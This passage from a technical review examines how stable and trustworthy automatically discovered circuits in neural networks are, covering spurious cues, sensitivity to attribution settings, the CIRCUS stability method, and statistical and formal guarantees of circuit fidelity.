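Automatic searches for spurious cues can fail in the same way. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) classifies the features that a vision transformer relies on by how often they occur with the class. A feature is spurious if it rarely occurs with the class and causal if it often does. If the model relied on water to recognize crocodiles and every crocodile photograph contained water, water would count as causal. The definition refers to an unbiased environment, so it only works if the dataset used to count co-occurrences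 also contains crocodiles on land.

Whether the water channel is a mistake depends on what the circuit is for. If the network uses water to recognize crocodiles, a circuit with the water channel describes the network correctly, even though water isn't part of the concept. This is quite plausible, since *Invisible Shortcuts* reports that models often predict the label when an image contains only the shortcut. An auditor would want to see the water channel in the circuit, and abstaining on it would hide the network's reliance on water.

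To tell whether the circuit responds to crocodiles or to water, the researcher needs photographs of crocodiles on land and of water without crocodiles. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model that associates waterbirds with water typically does worse on waterbirds photographed on land. It also notes that such cues are hard to identify without background labels, so the researcher usually has to suspect the water before testing for it.

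Language tasks can contain constant cues too. In the Greater-Than prompts that Anani and colleagues generated, the right answer is the year directly after the start year, such as 1800 after 1799, and the wrong answer is a later year, such as 1840. Both are greater than 1799, so a component that only adds one to the start year could look as stable on these prompts as one that compares years. The original task doesn't have this problem, because any later year counts as right.

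### The same examples with other settings

Even with an ideal concept dataset, the researcher has to choose how to score components, how to combine the scores from many examples, and which activations to substitute for the original ones. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings on the same data. The table shows their results for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. "Overlap" is the Jaccard index with the median circuit, which is always one of the seven circuits.

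| Scoring method | Combined by | Replacement activations | Greater-Than: edges | Greater-Than: overlap | IOI: edges | IOI: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | corrupted | 23 | 0.417 | 3 | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | corrupted | 17 | 0.098 | 12 | 0.125 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | corrupted | 10 | 0.086 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean | 28 | 1.000 | 7 | 0.182 |
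| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean per position | 33 | 0.298 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | corrupted | 16 | 0.571 | 7 | 0.182 |
| Gradients at both ends only | sum | corrupted | 16 | 0.419 | 9 | 0.071 |

An overlap of 0.086 means the 10-edge circuit shares three edges with the 28-edge median circuit. Size explains part of the low overlap, because circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't overlap by more than 0.36. The lowest overlap on IOI is 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge. Subject–verb agreement is less sensitive, with overlaps of at least 0.53.

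The circuit error doesn't help choose between these circuits. On Greater-Than, all five circuits with corrupted replacement activations have an error of 0.20, and even their KL divergences agree to two digits. The same happens on IOI, with an error of 0.69. Circuits this different are unlikely to match so closely if they have much influence on the output, so the error probably comes mostly from the corrupted activations around them.

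The clearest case of a stable but doubtful circuit is the single edge that EAP-IG returned for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small in every bootstrap resample. When Méloux and colleagues switched to the variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs, they got a circuit of 21 edges that didn't include that edge. The two circuits had almost the same error, at 0.06 and 0.05.

They also varied the data and the settings together and collected 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, so the results were far from random. Of those 464 edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Four appeared in more than 80%, according to the published list of frequencies, although a figure caption gives the number as seven. The most common edge, found in 91.5% of the circuits, runs from the second-to-last MLP to the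 output. This fits the hand-traced circuit, which also relies on the last MLPs. An edge that appears across many combinations of data and settings is more credible than one that persists across resamples under a single combination.

The corrupted prompt also matters. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The edges the search identified as important changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They point out that changing the amplitude changes the question, because weak noise shows which components pass on small deviations in the input and strong noise shows which pass on large ones. Two different circuits can therefore both be right, but a researcher who reports only one has to say which corruption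 produced it.

### CIRCUS: abstaining on edges that depend on the settings

CIRCUS, which Parekh published in March 2026, applies the idea of stability selection to pruning settings and leaves the data alone. It works on one prompt at a time:

1. Compute an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes include features learned by a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model that stands in for parts of the language model, and its weighted edges represent the direct effect of one node on another.
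2. Prune this graph with B different settings. Each setting has one threshold for nodes and one for edges. A node threshold of 0.6, for example, keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 60% of the total influence.
3. Give each edge a stability score s(e), which is its inclusion frequency over the B pruned graphs.

4. Put the edges with s(e) = 1 in the core circuit. Report those with a score of at least 0.5 as "contingent" alternatives, and reject the rest as noise.

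With nine settings, an edge that is kept in six of them scores 0.67 and counts as contingent. The extra steps add just 5.5% to the running time because the graph is computed only once.

Voting across settings adds nothing if the settings are nested, with each keeping all the edges of the one before and more, because the core circuit is then the same as the smallest pruned graph. Parekh therefore combines strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds and the reverse, such as (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95). But if the two thresholds acted independently, the edges that survive both settings would be the same ones that survive the single setting (0.6, 0.95), which is strict on both counts. This was the tightest setting in Parekh's nested comparison, and voting had little advantage over it in retained influence: its circuits scored 0.817 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.886 in Llama-3.2-1B, against 0.808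 and 0.892 for the nine-setting core.

Parekh tested 50 short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B. When only the pruning thresholds differed, two graphs of the same prompt overlapped by only about a third on average (0.33 and 0.35). The core was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. It retained more influence than the same number of the union's most influential edges on 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts, and more than random edges from the union on 37.

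The influence figures don't fit Parekh's definition, which divides the sum of the absolute edge weights in the circuit by the sum for the whole graph. By that definition, a random fortieth of the union should retain only 2–3% of the influence, and always less than the core, but on 13 prompts it retained at least as much. In a separate analysis with three settings, the core retained 78% of the influence and the contingent edges carried 45%, which adds up to more than 100%.

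A patching experiment gives better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh copied in the activations of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Copying all the nodes in the union gave a shift of 34.2. The core's nodes clearly matter, but copying them produced only slightly more than half the shift from copying the whole union.

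The stability score is a weaker guide to individual edges. Its rank correlation with the estimated effect of removing an edge was only 0.29. On 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the best single setting for that prompt beat the core, although a researcher couldn't know in advance which setting that would be.

CIRCUS does not guarantee a limit on the number of false edges, because its settings are a fixed list rather than random draws. A different list would give different scores. All the pruned graphs also come from the same attribution graph, so if the transcoder represents the model badly, the errors can appear under every setting. Each graph describes only one prompt, so a core edge may be missing from the graph for another prompt.

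### Guarantees about a circuit's behaviour

Three other approaches check how a circuit behaves, but none guarantees that a search on different examples would find the same circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops statistical tests for circuits that researchers have already found. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for measurements on a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses mathematical proofs to check a circuit's behavior.

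| Approach | Held fixed | What varies | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | Model, base algorithm and settings | A limited number of examples | Most runs still make the same decision on each decided component |
| Parekh | Model, prompt and attribution graph | Pruning thresholds | Nothing beyond the settings tried |
| Shi and colleagues | Circuit and task | Sampled examples and random comparison circuits | At most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the tested hypothesis |
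| Asiaee | Circuit, score, and the distributions of inputs and interventions | The inputs and interventions drawn | With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the interval contains the true average score |
| Hadad and colleagues, input guarantee | Circuit and replacement activations | Every input in a region | The circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's |
| Hadad and colleagues, patching guarantee | Circuit and test inputs | Every set of replacement activations that inputs from a region can produce | The same |

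Shi and colleagues proposed three strict tests for circuits. The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often, the model without the circuit should retain no information about the task, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small failed all three, although both were more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. About half of the Greater-Than edges could be removed without making the circuit less faithful, and about 20% of the IOI edges could be removed with little effect.

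Passing either of the first two tests means only that the data revealed no problem, so passing is easier with a small sample. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real problem.

Researchers often look at results during an experiment and stop when they like what they see, which makes a normal confidence interval invalid. Asiaee also addresses this problem, using intervals that stay valid whenever the researcher stops. The simplest divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, assigning 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth so that the shares add up to δ. After 2,000 tests, this widens a 95% interval from about ±0.03 to ±0.07. A more complex version adapts to how much the scores vary, and in the IOI experiment it narrowed the interval to about ±0.005.

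That experiment measured recovery, the share of the clean logit difference that returns when the circuit's clean activations replace the corrupted ones. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and 357 prompt pairs were enough to establish that its true average was at least 95%. But a circuit of only three name movers recovered 96.4%. The name movers' clean activations already contain what earlier heads computed about the repeated name, so the test can't detect when those heads are missing. A circuit can therefore have a high, precisely estimated recovery without explaining how the model finds the answer.

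The score also depends heavily on the intervention. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. In both the full and the reduced network, Asiaee then replaced some of the remaining units' activations with their values for another image, and checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of having its activation replaced, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee states that the method solves the problem of estimating a chosen quantity, but leaves open whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

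Hadad and colleagues find circuits using proofs instead of sampled inputs. Their algorithm starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time. It removes a component only if a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs, proves that the remaining circuit stays close to the full network. The proof must cover every image that small pixel changes to a given set of images can produce. To compare the circuit with the full network, they join the two into one larger network with a shared input.

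They compared this with the same algorithm using sampled images instead of proofs:

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Proved circuits that hold | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, proved | Mean time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
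| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each to find. Requiring proofs adds only a few components to a circuit, and the proofs show that circuits that match the model on a sample often fail to match it on nearby inputs. But current verifiers can't handle large models, and the experiments used small image networks. The proofs also cover only slight pixel changes, which never turn a crocodile in the water into a crocodile on land, so a circuit that includes the water channel could still pass.

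Several circuits can match a network exactly, and removing components one at a time doesn't always lead to the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Its output is the XOR of all six nodes, which always equals x₂. The first node computes x₂, so it reproduces the network's output by itself. The second and third both compute x₁ and cancel each other out, so the first three nodes also form a valid circuit. Removing any one of these three nodes breaks the circuit, so testing them one at a time would not reveal that the second and third can be removed together without harm.
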